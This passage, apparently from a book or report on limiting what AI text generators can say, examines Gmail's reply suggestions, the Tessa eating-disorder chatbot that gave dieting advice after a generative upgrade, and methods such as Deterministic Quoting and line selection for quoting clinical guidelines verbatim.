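A list of pronouns misses other words that imply a gender, such as "salesman", and Reuters found that predictive keyboards from Google and Apple still suggested that word. Smart Compose was about to expand into French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, in which many adjectives also have a gender. In French, a man writes "je suis content" for "I am happy" and a woman writes "je suis contente". Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, told Reuters that each language needs its own definition of what is inappropriate, and that this takes a lot of human oversight.

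### Which safeguards moved to Smart Compose

| Safeguard | In Smart Reply | In Smart Compose |
|---|---|---|
| Approved complete replies | Every suggestion comes from *R* | Lost |
| Only sentences that many people have written | Follows from how Google built *R* | Lost; replaced by tests for memorisation |
| A choice between yes and no | Diversity rule | Lost; the user sees one suggestion |
| Showing nothing in doubtful cases | Depends on the incoming email | Depends mainly on the suggestion's probability |
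| Banned words | Google removes replies from the list | The program drops words or suggestions as they arise |
| Placeholders for names and phone numbers in training data | Yes | Yes |
| The user accepts or ignores the text | Yes | Yes |

The bans were easy to reuse in another product, as wordfilter would be. Google also applied the pronoun ban to Smart Reply's list, and Reuters reported that Google barred its predictive products from using slurs and expletives or mentioning business rivals and tragic events. Someone can apply such a ban to a fixed list once and inspect the result, but Smart Compose has to apply it to every suggestion.

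The loss of approved replies matters less than it would in a chatbot, because the user has already begun the sentence. Someone who types "Leave me" probably wants to say "Leave me alone". Smart Reply had no opening words to go on, so without an approved list it might have suggested "Leave me alone" as a reply to a colleague's friendly question.

### Gmail's replies today

With Gemini, Google went back to suggesting complete replies, but without Smart Reply's restriction to short stock phrases. In September 2024 it began offering business and other paying customers longer replies based on the content of the email (*Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies*, 2024). In April 2025 Google still offered the older short replies to all Gmail users, and in more languages than the new ones.

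In January 2026 Google introduced Suggested Replies as an update to Smart Replies, starting with English in the United States. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives the example of an aunt who asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Gemini drafts an answer in the user's style, which the user can edit and approve. Google's description of the feature doesn't mention a list of approved replies.

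Suggested Replies can also take details from the user's other emails, such as flight times and hotel booking codes. The user can see which emails Gemini used but can't change the selection. Google warns in its help pages that Gemini's suggestions may be inaccurate or inappropriate. It also says there that personalised replies require a paid plan, although its January announcement presented replies in the user's own style as free for everyone.

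These details make a reply more useful but give it more ways to go wrong. A reply with a flight time can give the wrong one, while "Yes, I'll be there" contains hardly any facts. The privacy risk has also changed. BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI* reports that Google said at a press briefing it would not train future models on email content. If it keeps to that, future models will not learn one user's private sentences and repeat them to another. But Gemini could still put a private detail from the user's own mailbox into a reply to someone who should not have it, and the main protection against that is the user reading the draft.

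Smart Compose still exists, in five languages, and Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* warns that its predictions may be factually incorrect. A newer tool, Help Me Write, drafts entire emails from a short instruction. On 10 November 2026 Google (2026) began extending a version without personalisation to all adult users of Workspace, its paid service for organisations, with the feature switched on by default. According to company data in Fortune (2026), 70% of business users who tried Help Me Write accepted Gemini's suggestion. That figure does not measure how carefully they read it, and a whole email takes much longer to check than a short reply such as "Sounds good!"

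## Tessa: a scripted health chatbot that was given generated answers

Unlike a Gmail suggestion, which the user can ignore before it reaches anyone, a health chatbot's reply goes straight to the person it might harm. Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, and its designers at first limited it to replies that people had written in advance. The company that ran it then added a feature that generated new answers. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, took Tessa off its website because it had been giving dieting advice, even to a tester who said she had an eating disorder.

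### A course in prewritten messages

Tessa's material came from Student Bodies, an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question harmful thoughts and change their habits. The course helped more when a trained moderator encouraged the participants. But moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, according to The Hospitalist (2022), and few organisations could have afforded to offer the moderated course widely. The researchers hoped that a chatbot could do part of the moderator's job.

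*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built Tessa. The chatbot led women aged 18 to 30 through an introduction and eight conversations, in a fixed order, on subjects such as the ideal of thinness, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. The researchers wrote the messages, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied the software. After each question, Tessa waited for the user to type something and then sent the next prewritten message.

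An algorithm in the software classified what the user typed as positive, negative or unsure, so that the researchers could write a different reply for each. Keywords could also start one of X2AI's own modules. If a user typed "hurting myself", for example, a crisis module took over, which could refer her to a hotline.

Chan and colleagues call Tessa a "hybrid" because of the sorting algorithm. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based. They cite its sometimes unsuitable replies, but these are weak evidence, because a fixed script can produce such replies without any AI, and Chan and colleagues used the algorithm to reduce them. The algorithm also chose only among sentences that people had written, so Tessa's replies were still limited to a fixed set.

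### What the trial measured

Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues tested Tessa on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder and published the results in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They randomly gave 352 women access to Tessa, put the other 348 on a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months. In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and a negative number means the Tessa group did better. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small.

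| Outcome | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about weight and shape | *d* = −0.20 | *d* = −0.19 |
| Acceptance of the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall symptoms of eating disorders | *d* = −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

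The last row is the most encouraging, though an odds ratio can make a benefit sound larger than it is. If 80% of the women on the waiting list had remained free of an eating disorder, a ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 90% of the women in the Tessa group had too. The 95% confidence interval at six months ran from 1.26 to 3.59, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Hospitalist that the study was innovative but "very preliminary", even though she sits on the board of NEDA, which helped to fund the trial. Comparing a program with a waiting list shows whether it is better than nothing, but not whether it is better than other help.

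The trial compared the health of two groups and did not count unsuitable replies. A chatbot could improve a group's average health while saying something damaging to a few of its members, and finding those cases requires reading the conversations.

### Praise for the wrong answer

Chan and colleagues read the transcripts of Tessa's conversations with users. From September 2019 to May 2020, 2,409 people, most of whom came through social media, sent Tessa 52,129 comments, and Tessa sent about 105,000 messages. Seven of the researchers divided up the transcripts, flagged whatever seemed wrong and discussed it in team meetings. The reading took no more than 60 hours in total.

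Their study gives no overall rate of unsuitable replies. The reviewers had no common scoring rules and did not measure how often they agreed, because their aim was to repair the script. The closest thing to a rate comes from the period starting 10 March 2020, after many repairs, when they read 26,305 lines of user comments and found "only several minor errors". That is reassuring, but the reviewers had also written the script.

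The early replies contained a lot of praise, which the researchers had included to encourage users to continue. Tessa asked users for a few things that made them feel good about themselves. One replied that they hated their appearance, that their personality "sucks" and that they had no friends or achievements, and Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recognise such a moment. A third set "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back.

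As with "I think so", a reviewer reading these replies on a list would have found nothing wrong with them. The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and added replies for people who struggled with a question. The chatbot now answered "Don't eat" by thanking the user for thinking about the question. This reply no longer praised starving, but it didn't respond to the danger either, because a sentence that has to suit every possible answer will usually be bland.

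The crisis module also misinterpreted users' messages. One user planned to stop taking part in negative talk about bodies and wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations". Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the program looped until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left. The module started nine times during the study. The researchers kept it because it might catch a real crisis, but they switched off less important triggers such as "change the subject".

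The most common weakness was that the script did not cover what a user asked. One user noted that eating when hungry is different from eating three meals and two snacks a day, and asked which to do. Tessa sent a chart for judging hunger. When asked other questions, it replied that it had no answer yet and returned to the script. These replies annoyed people, and some left, but the replies contained no bad advice.

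### The upgrade

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, told The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the company added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, later in 2022. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Rauws described a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used a generative model to compose replies. Tessa could then answer the questions it had declined when it was fully scripted.

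The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating disorders association in Massachusetts. Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Ostroff saw this as diet culture, which sorts foods into good and bad. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the passage quickly disappeared.

In March 2023, shortly after the staff of its telephone helpline formed a union, NEDA told them and the helpline's volunteers that it would close the line. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, announced a pivot to "AI-assisted technology" in an email that named Tessa. She later said that closing the helpline and offering Tessa were separate decisions, and NEDA had never meant Tessa to provide the same human connection. In late May, news of the closure drew many people to Tessa, including critics who wanted to see what it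 would say.

One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorders field who had been ill herself. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it offered resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and aiming for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also suggested measuring body fat with skinfold calipers. The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) reports that when Maxwell mentioned having used calipers during her eating disorder, Tessa suggested where to buy them.

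Maxwell published her experience, and NEDA officials called her claims a lie. They deleted their post after she sent them screenshots, according to her account in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). Alexis Conason, a psychologist, then got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

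### Who knew what

At first, NEDA told Cheddar News that someone had "hacked" the chatbot and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson reported that Rauws was still trying to work out how a "closed system" had delivered such content. Soon afterwards, Rauws told reporters about the 2022 upgrade, which meant that the system had stopped being closed months earlier.

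Maxwell opened with a question that any visitor to the site might ask, and she got calorie targets from Tessa without using any technical trick. Some other visitors may well have tried to trick the chatbot. Thompson said that traffic had risen by 600% and that Cass had seen signs of "bad actors".

Cass, NEDA and the researchers still disagreed about several things:

| Question | NEDA or the researchers | Cass |
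|---|---|---|
| Did NEDA agree to generated answers? | Thompson: Cass never told NEDA, which would not have approved | Rauws: the change was part of NEDA's contract |
| Who wrote the snack passage of October 2022? | Fitzsimmons-Craft: not her team, and it was not in the program they designed | Rauws: it was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI |
| Did a generated answer cause trouble earlier in 2023? | Thompson: she did not know which case Rauws meant | Rauws: yes, NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it right away |

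Both statements about the contract could be true, because it might have allowed upgrades in general without anyone at NEDA realising that an upgrade could let Tessa compose its own advice. The Wall Street Journal and Michigan Public report both claims without quoting the contract, so their readers cannot check either one. NEDA did not pay for the service, which may partly explain why it had so little control over the software, though neither side says so.

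The statements about the snack passage are also compatible. X2AI's platform already had prewritten modules that the researchers had not designed for Body Positive, such as those for crises and swearing. The passage could have come from another part of Cass's material, though this is only a guess. If Rauws is right that a person wrote it, a fixed script failed too, and the people who approved its replies may not have known about eating disorders.

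### Why good sources and disclaimers did not help

Rauws defended the new feature by saying that its data came only from authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. The weight-loss advice did recommend seeing a healthcare provider, and *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, notes that Tessa also warned against losing weight rapidly.

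The advice was conventional. Screenshots in Q107's *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice* describe one to two pounds a week as a "safe and sustainable" rate of weight loss. A model that rewrites trusted documents can also introduce errors, but Tessa could have copied a reputable leaflet word for word and still given these users harmful advice.

A calorie target can become part of an eating disorder. Kendrin Sonneville, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, told The New York Times that patients recover partly by learning to trust their sense of hunger. Counting calories replaces that sense with an external rule. BBC News' *Eating disorder group pulls chatbot sharing diet advice* (2023) cites the American Academy of Family Physicians, which warns that encouraging weight loss can lead people already struggling with weight stigma to binge,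 restrict food or purge.

Conason told Tessa that she had gained weight, hated her body and had an eating disorder, and the chatbot still recommended a "safe daily calorie deficit". That wording would reassure an ordinary dieter, but no deficit is safe advice for someone whose illness consists of restricting food.

A disclaimer works when most readers can use the advice and only a few should check with a doctor first. On NEDA's website, much of the audience needed to check first. The disclaimer also left the number on the screen, where a person determined to lose weight could use it without seeing a doctor.

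The original script dealt with the problem simply because its writers knew their audience. Thompson said that the eating disorder experts behind Tessa would never have scripted such content. Their knowledge of the audience guided which sentences they wrote, but nobody had turned it into a written rule that a new component could follow. Authoritative sources on nutrition would not supply this knowledge, since most of them address the general public.

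An output filter might have provided some protection. Blocking calorie targets and rates of weight loss would probably have stopped the replies to Maxwell and Conason, and hardly anyone needs either from an eating disorders charity. The filter would have missed the snack passage, which mentions neither. It also would not have helped a user who wrote "Don't eat", because the dangerous words were in her message and an output filter checks only the chatbot's replies.

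### How rare were the harmful replies?

Thompson told VentureBeat that Tessa had gone "off messaging" in 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25 messages (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). Rauws gave the same percentage. Neither explained who had counted, or whether the count would include a reply like the one about snacks.

Even if the count is right, it divides by the wrong number for judging the new feature. Let *q* be the share of messages that the generator wrote, *h*ₛ the harmful share of scripted messages and *h*₉ the harmful share of generated ones. The overall harmful share is then:

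*h* = (1 − *q*) × *h*ₛ + *q* × *h*₉

If the script was harmless and the generator wrote 2% of all messages, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean that 5% of the generated answers were harmful. Nobody has published the real value of *q*. The rate could be higher for questions about losing weight, and Conason got much the same advice as Maxwell, which suggests that such replies were not isolated.

### ED ESSI and JEM keep to the script

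Developers in the field have mostly stayed with prewritten replies. A group at Monash University in Melbourne built ED ESSI, a chatbot for people waiting for treatment. Former patients and health professionals helped design it and considered a fixed script the safest choice. The chatbot leads the user through a single session of about 30 minutes on the effects of starvation, the cycle that keeps an eating disorder going, and regular eating.

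Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues tested it on 60 people in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025). Half used the chatbot and half received information sheets on the same topics, a tougher comparison than in Tessa's trial, where the control group received nothing while waiting. Both groups started with an average symptom score of 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 6. After three months the average was 3.1 in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, and the difference in change between the groups was significant (*P* = .003). Anxiety and the disruption of daily life also improved more with the chatbot. By then 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of 30 in the control group.

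The paper's abstract also reports a greater reduction in depression in the chatbot group than in the control group, but the paper's results do not support this. Depression fell significantly only in the chatbot group, but the two groups' changes did not differ significantly (*P* = .251). The participants and researchers also knew who had received the chatbot, which can bias answers to questionnaires.

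Sharp and colleagues report no adverse events among 30 users, which is weak evidence of safety. If a chatbot harmed one user in eleven, about 6% of 30-user trials would still record no harm. The trial also excluded people at high medical or psychiatric risk. Clinicians can read everything ED ESSI is able to say, which is a better reason for confidence.

JEM, from the same university, is open to anyone who visits its web page in Australia or Canada. It offers information and short exercises through buttons and accepts typed questions, which software matches to a prepared topic. If nothing matches, JEM replies that it is "just a simple bot", asks the user to try the buttons and lists crisis services. A typed phrase such as "I want to kill myself" leads directly to those services. Much like Tessa's original script, the fallback leaves some questions unanswered, but it at least tells the user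 where to go.

*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 230 users answered a survey during JEM's first six months in each country. Average satisfaction was 76.1 out of 100 in Australia and 78.8 in Canada, and about 92% said they had found the information they wanted. In other surveys, users reported their mood immediately before and after an exercise. Among 146 Australians who practised managing unhelpful thoughts, average anxiety fell from 63.0 to 53.9 out of 100.

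The researchers acknowledge that the study had no control group, so the fall in anxiety may have had other causes. JEM recorded 8,194 sessions in the two periods, but users chose whether to respond to the survey, and people who disliked the chatbot may have closed the page. Users reported no adverse events, but the researchers did not assess every safety outcome. More than half of the respondents thought they might have an eating disorder, so the survey at least shows that people at risk use such a chatbot.

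### What the old evidence still covered

When Google replaced the model behind Smart Reply in 2017, every suggestion still came from the same kind of approved list, so the guarantee carried over. Tessa lost that guarantee the day Cass switched on a feature that could send text from outside its list, whether or not anyone had yet received a bad answer. The upgrade may have looked as routine as Google's, because Tessa kept its name and its place on NEDA's website and still ran Body Positive.

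The trial results remained true, and they may still have applied to a woman who completed the eight conversations and never asked a question that reached the generator. They did not cover the generated answers, because the trial had not included any. Sharp, Torous and West make the general point that results for a rule-based chatbot may not hold for an AI one, or for the same AI chatbot after an upgrade.

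Tessa's audience had also changed. The researchers' screening survey referred people who already seemed to have an eating disorder to other help, but anyone could open the chatbot on NEDA's site. Some of these visitors would have been at risk even from the old script, which included a session on healthy eating. A new trial would therefore have needed to test the new answers on people like the actual visitors, or at least to have experts question Tessa as Conason did.

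Chan and colleagues had already seen an update cause a smaller failure. In January 2020, a new reminder message stopped users from unsubscribing, and one of them typed "STOP" and "GO AWAY" without effect. They advised developers to keep reading transcripts even after a program seems finished, because any change can introduce new faults. Following this advice for Tessa would have required someone with clinical knowledge to read the transcripts, including the generated answers.

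Rauws said that Cass fixed flaws in less than an hour once users pointed them out. But a generator may give the same advice in different words the next day, and by the time anyone complains, a user has already read it. Thompson promised that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content, which is possible only if the content is finite. As of July 2026, Sharp, Marini and colleagues knew of no public return of Tessa.

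## Clinical guidelines: the model selects and the software quotes

Tessa's original script contained only human-written replies, but it often had no answer to a user's question. Hospitals have much more approved text, because their clinical guidelines tell doctors how to diagnose and treat many conditions. But the right line is hard to find, because a doctor who needs a dose has to find the guideline on the hospital's intranet and then read through it.

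A RAG chatbot can search clinical guidelines, but it rewrites what it finds and may get a dose wrong in doing so. Some developers therefore have a language model identify the passage that answers the question, and ordinary software copies that passage from the source to the screen. The model can't change the wording, although it may still pick the wrong passage.

### Deterministic Quoting

Matt Yeung and colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described such a method in 2024 and called it Deterministic Quoting. They started from an ordinary RAG system and changed it to work as follows:

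1. Software gives each chunk, usually a paragraph, a unique *reference string*, such as the document's title followed by a section number.
2. The retriever labels each chunk that it passes to the model with this string.
3. The model writes a short answer and adds quotations, starting each one with the reference string of its chunk.
4. The software keeps the reference strings and throws away the model's version of the quoted text.
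5. The software looks up each string in its index and inserts the stored chunk. If no chunk has that string, it treats the quotation as invalid.
6. The screen shows the inserted text in a blue box with a link to the source, and the model's own sentences on a white background.

Suppose a guideline specifies 5 mg and the model misquotes it as 50 mg. The software discards the model's quotation, so the blue box shows 5 mg. The model's own sentence next to the box may still give 50 mg, because nothing checks it. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) made this point when he recommended the method on his blog, and added that the model may also pick misleading quotations.

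Much of the work is preparing the documents. Each chunk needs a unique reference string, or the lookup could return the wrong chunk. Section titles may not be enough, because many documents may have a "Section 1: Introduction" and a collection may contain several revisions of one document. The basic version displays only whole chunks, so splitting a document in the wrong place could leave out a warning, as with the painkiller leaflet.

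Invetech compared the method with an ordinary RAG system on 60 questions. Errors outside the quotations fell from 12% to 2% (about seven errors to one), and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88% (about 50 questions to 53). Three more answers could easily be chance. The drop in errors is more striking, but Invetech had only hoped that the method would not make the rest of the answer worse. The errors may have fallen because a model states fewer facts itself when quotations supply them. The company calls the results preliminary, and nobody else can repeat the test because the questions are unpublished.

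### Why an instruction to copy is not enough

If a developer skipped the lookup and told the model to copy the source word for word, the model could still get a word wrong, because an instruction is only a soft constraint.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 14 language models 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to support each claim with an exact quotation. Software then searched for each quotation in the section the model had cited, allowing small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle. Most of the models scored above 97%, but only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations and 66.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's passed.

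Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly, but a model with a true error rate of about 0.4%, or one quotation in 230, could also make no errors in that many attempts. The result also applies only to that version of the model and those guidelines.

A model can also misquote a source even when it copies every word correctly. *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes a case where GPT-5 joined text from separate places in a transcript and returned it as one passage.

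Software can catch such errors by comparing each quotation with the source and rejecting any that differ. This external control also guarantees verbatim quotations, but it would have rejected about a third of GPT-4.1 mini's. With a lookup, the software has to reject only references that don't exist. A third approach blocks wrong tokens while the model writes the quotation.

Exact quotations may also fail to support the sentences next to them. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one answer, it advised a pregnant woman to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. The quotation recommended the aspirin but did not mention the twelfth week. A language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

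Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the sections the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search those sections, the supported share rose to 85.1%. The claims were therefore better supported than their quotations showed, but a doctor who read only the quotations could not have known that. Deterministic Quoting has the same weakness, since it guarantees only the text inside the blue box, but the box may make the sentence beside it look equally reliable.

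### Choosing lines by number

A system can avoid unsupported sentences by showing only text from the source. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a chatbot, built for University College London Hospital (UCLH). It used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model small enough to run on the hospital's own server. The model first chose a topic from a list. It then received the question and the matching guideline with numbered lines, and returned only the numbers of the relevant lines. Software then printed those lines.

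If the guideline consists of lines *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ and the model returns a set of numbers *S*, the answer is:

*y* = all lines *L*ᵢ with *i* in *S*, in their original order

Every word of *y* comes from the guideline, whatever numbers the model returns. Here is an invented guideline on blood clots, with an invented drug called zelparin:

| Number | Line |
|---|---|
| 1 | TREATMENT: Adults: zelparin 10 mg twice a day. |
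| 2 | TREATMENT: Severe kidney disease: zelparin 5 mg once a day. |
| 3 | TREATMENT: Do not give zelparin to patients on dialysis. |
| 4 | PREVENTION: Severe kidney disease: zelparin 2 mg once a day. |
| 5 | MONITORING: Repeat the blood count after three days. |

A doctor asks, "How much zeloparin should I give to treat a clot in a patient with severe kidney disease?" The misspelled drug name does not matter, because the software prints the guideline's spelling. The best selection is lines 2 and 3, but the model might return something else:

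| The model returns | The doctor receives |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 | The right dose and the warning about dialysis |
| 2 | The right dose without the warning |
| 1–5 | Everything necessary, along with two wrong doses |
| 4 | A wrong dose, quoted perfectly |
| 9 | Nothing, because the guideline has no line 9 |

The software can detect only the last of these errors. If the model returns 4, the doctor sees the dose for preventing a clot, which is less than half the dose for treating one. Comparing the answer with the source would not reveal the mistake, because the line is quoted exactly from the right guideline. The only clue is the word "PREVENTION" in the section name, which Ive and colleagues added to each line to help the model choose. Without the section name, lines 2 and 4 would differ only in the dose.

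*Clean & Clear* contains a similar mistake in a sample prompt. The question asks for the definition of a hypertensive emergency, which is dangerously high blood pressure with organ damage. The sample answer is line 1, which defines hypertensive urgency, where there is no organ damage. The correct definition is in line 0. This may be a slip in the printed example, but a real system would make the same mistake if the model counted lines from one and the software counted from zero.

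The guideline's lines were approved together as a whole document, but nobody approved every possible selection from them. A guideline of 73 lines allows 2⁷³ selections, or about 9 × 10²¹, which is too many for people to check even though they can check each line. The botmakers' word lists had the same problem.

Ive and colleagues tested the model's selections against lines that doctors had chosen. Across six guidelines, the model selected all of the doctors' lines (100% *recall*), but on average only 43% of the lines it selected were ones the doctors had chosen (43% *precision*).

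The perfect recall came from a test that combined five runs of the model for each question. When seven doctors tried the chatbot, it ran only once per question, and they reported a major omission in 2 of 55 answers. They still found the answers to three questions faster with the chatbot, taking 34 seconds on average compared with 90 seconds by hand.

The doctors also wanted to know why the chatbot had chosen its lines. The researchers had a related model explain its choices, and two doctors judged 18 of these explanations. They found minor flaws in four and a major flaw in one. If the chatbot showed such explanations, users would again be reading unchecked generated text.

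### SafeLLM: four ways to select text

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, compared line selection with other methods on three collections of guidelines:

- **UCLH:** 96 questions on 24 acute conditions. The guidelines are short protocols, and doctors made the reference answers by selecting lines from them.
- **Somerset NHS Foundation Trust:** 50 questions on six longer guidelines, mostly about complications of cancer and its treatment. Clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words.
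- **NICE, which issues national guidelines in the UK:** 500 questions on ten guidelines. GPT-4o mini generated patient scenarios, questions and matching passages, and experts reviewed them.

In each method, the model first chooses one guideline from an index. If it chooses the wrong one, every line it then selects comes from the wrong document. The researchers argue that a question on a hospital ward usually concerns one main problem, so a single guideline is normally enough.

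With COPY, the model writes out the relevant sentences from the guideline. With LINES, it returns line numbers and software retrieves the text. Junior imitates a junior doctor who answers from memory and then looks up the guideline. The model first drafts an answer without any documents, then copies guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft. With Safety, the model is told to copy the smallest set of sentences that answers the question and includes any safety-critical information, and to label the purpose of each sentence.

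Only LINES guarantees verbatim quotation. In the other three methods, the model writes the sentences itself, so how closely they match the source depends on how well it follows the instruction to copy.

The prompts also asked for different amounts of text. Ive and colleagues describe LINES as choosing the minimal set of lines, but their published prompt asks for the maximum number of relevant lines and tells the model to include any line it is unsure about. These are the results for UCLH with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with precision and recall now measured in words:

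| Method | Amount of text requested | Average answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | Minimum | 45 words | 79% | 83% |
| Safety | Minimum | 45 words | 74% | 80% |
| LINES | Maximum | 109 words | 54% | 94% |
| Junior | Maximum | 118 words | 42% | 87% |

The two methods that instructed the model to select as little text as possible gave answers of the same length, and the two that instructed it to select as much as possible gave answers more than twice as long. The high recall of LINES may therefore come largely from its instruction to select as much as possible. With an instruction to give the fewest possible line numbers, LINES would still guarantee verbatim quotes but might omit as much as COPY does.

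Ive and colleagues consider LINES the strongest method because missing information can endanger a patient. COPY had a higher F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally (77% against 63%). The choice between them depends on how much worse it is to leave out a necessary line than to add an unnecessary one.

### What the clinicians found

Three clinicians rated the LINES and Safety answers to all 96 UCLH questions, comparing them with the original guidelines. They judged how relevant each answer was and whether it contained too little or too much:

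| Rating | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 67 (69.8%) | 82 (85.4%) |
| Relevant | 25 (26.0%) | 8 (8.3%) |
| Irrelevant | 4 (4.2%) | 6 (6.2%) |
| Just right | 60 (62.5%) | 49 (51.0%) |
| Minor omission | 8 (8.3%) | 18 (18.8%) |
| Major omission | 0 | 16 (16.7%) |
| Minor addition | 22 (22.9%) | 12 (12.5%) |
| Major addition | 6 (6.2%) | 1 (1.0%) |

Safety's answers were more often very relevant, but one in six had a major omission, even though the prompt told the model to include safety-critical information. When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, Safety gave the main drugs but left out the medicine that protects the stomach and the follow-up with a cardiologist. The model had to judge which details were critical while keeping the answer as short as possible.

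The extra text in LINES answers was often harmless. When asked where to refer a patient with pancreatitis, LINES listed the right contacts and added sections on imaging and further care. A doctor can skip an unnecessary section but may not notice that a necessary one is missing. Judged by major faults alone, Safety would be better only if a major addition did more than about three times the harm of a major omission.

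The ratings have weaknesses. All three clinicians were study authors, and one had helped create the UCLH questions and answers. They rated only 12 questions in common, and agreed unanimously on completeness for six and on relevance for three, though most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. They found no major omissions in 96 answers, but the true rate could still be about 3%. The four irrelevant LINES answers presumably also left out what the doctor had asked for, so the raters must not have counted this as a major omission.

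They did not rate COPY, so their results show that LINES omitted less than Safety, but not whether doctors would prefer LINES to plain copying.

### Why answers grew long on national guidelines

LINES gave longer answers as the guidelines grew longer, although the reference answers did not:

| | UCLH | Somerset | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guideline | 73 lines | 438 lines | 881 lines |
| Reference answer | 39 words | 37 words | 28 words |
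| COPY answer | 45 words | 41 words | 46–69 words |
| LINES answer | 109 words | 147 words | 223–441 words |

The NICE figures come from three other models, so the change of model may explain part of the increase. GPT-5 mini wrote the longest answers, at 441 words, which is more than half the length of an average UCLH guideline.

The prompt probably explains much of this. If a model includes every line that might be relevant, a longer guideline gives it more chances to include an unnecessary one. If four lines were relevant and the model wrongly selected 5% of the others, it would add about three unnecessary lines from a 73-line guideline, but about 44 from an 881-line one. Line numbers also make long answers easy to produce, because "120–180" takes only a few tokens, whereas COPY has to write out every word.

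The NICE questions were broader too. One describes a 68-year-old with high blood pressure, diabetes, tiredness and swollen ankles, and asks about tests, first treatment and referral. Many lines in a national guideline could apply to this patient, and a reference answer of about 28 words can hardly cover them all. Some of the text counted as unnecessary may therefore have been useful.

Junior did better on these documents. It found 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers and used 96 to 193 words, while LINES found 85% to 94%. The draft from memory may have helped the model recognise the right passage in a long text. A version of Junior that returned line numbers could keep this advantage and also guarantee verbatim quotes, but Ive and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

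Another remedy is to give the model only the most promising sections. For Somerset, this shortened the LINES answers from 147 to 117 words and raised their word recall from 57% to 65%. For NICE, the researchers reduced each guideline to about 800 words, but the results table lists exactly the same answer lengths and word scores as for the full-guideline test, so it can't show whether the answers became shorter. The scores for medical terms do differ, with LINES's recall falling to between 72% and 73%. If those scores are right, the preselection may have discarded passages needed for the answers.

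### VerbatimRAG and ACL-Verbatim

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, extracts sentences or shorter passages, known as spans, rather than whole lines of a document. In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) used an early version to answer clinicians' questions from patients' hospital records. An extractor marked the relevant sentences, a language model wrote a template for the answer, and software filled the template with the marked sentences.

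On the test questions, precision was 48.1% and recall 56.8% when only essential sentences counted as correct. The contest limited answers to 75 words. When an answer was too long, a language model shortened it, so the answer was no longer guaranteed to be verbatim.

The template can mislead even when every quotation is exact. In one of the researchers' examples, the generated heading introduces the reasons for an emergency operation on a ruptured artery. One of the three sentences below it, copied word for word from the record, says that the wound is healing well. The heading gives that sentence a false meaning, because a healing wound cannot be a reason for the operation.

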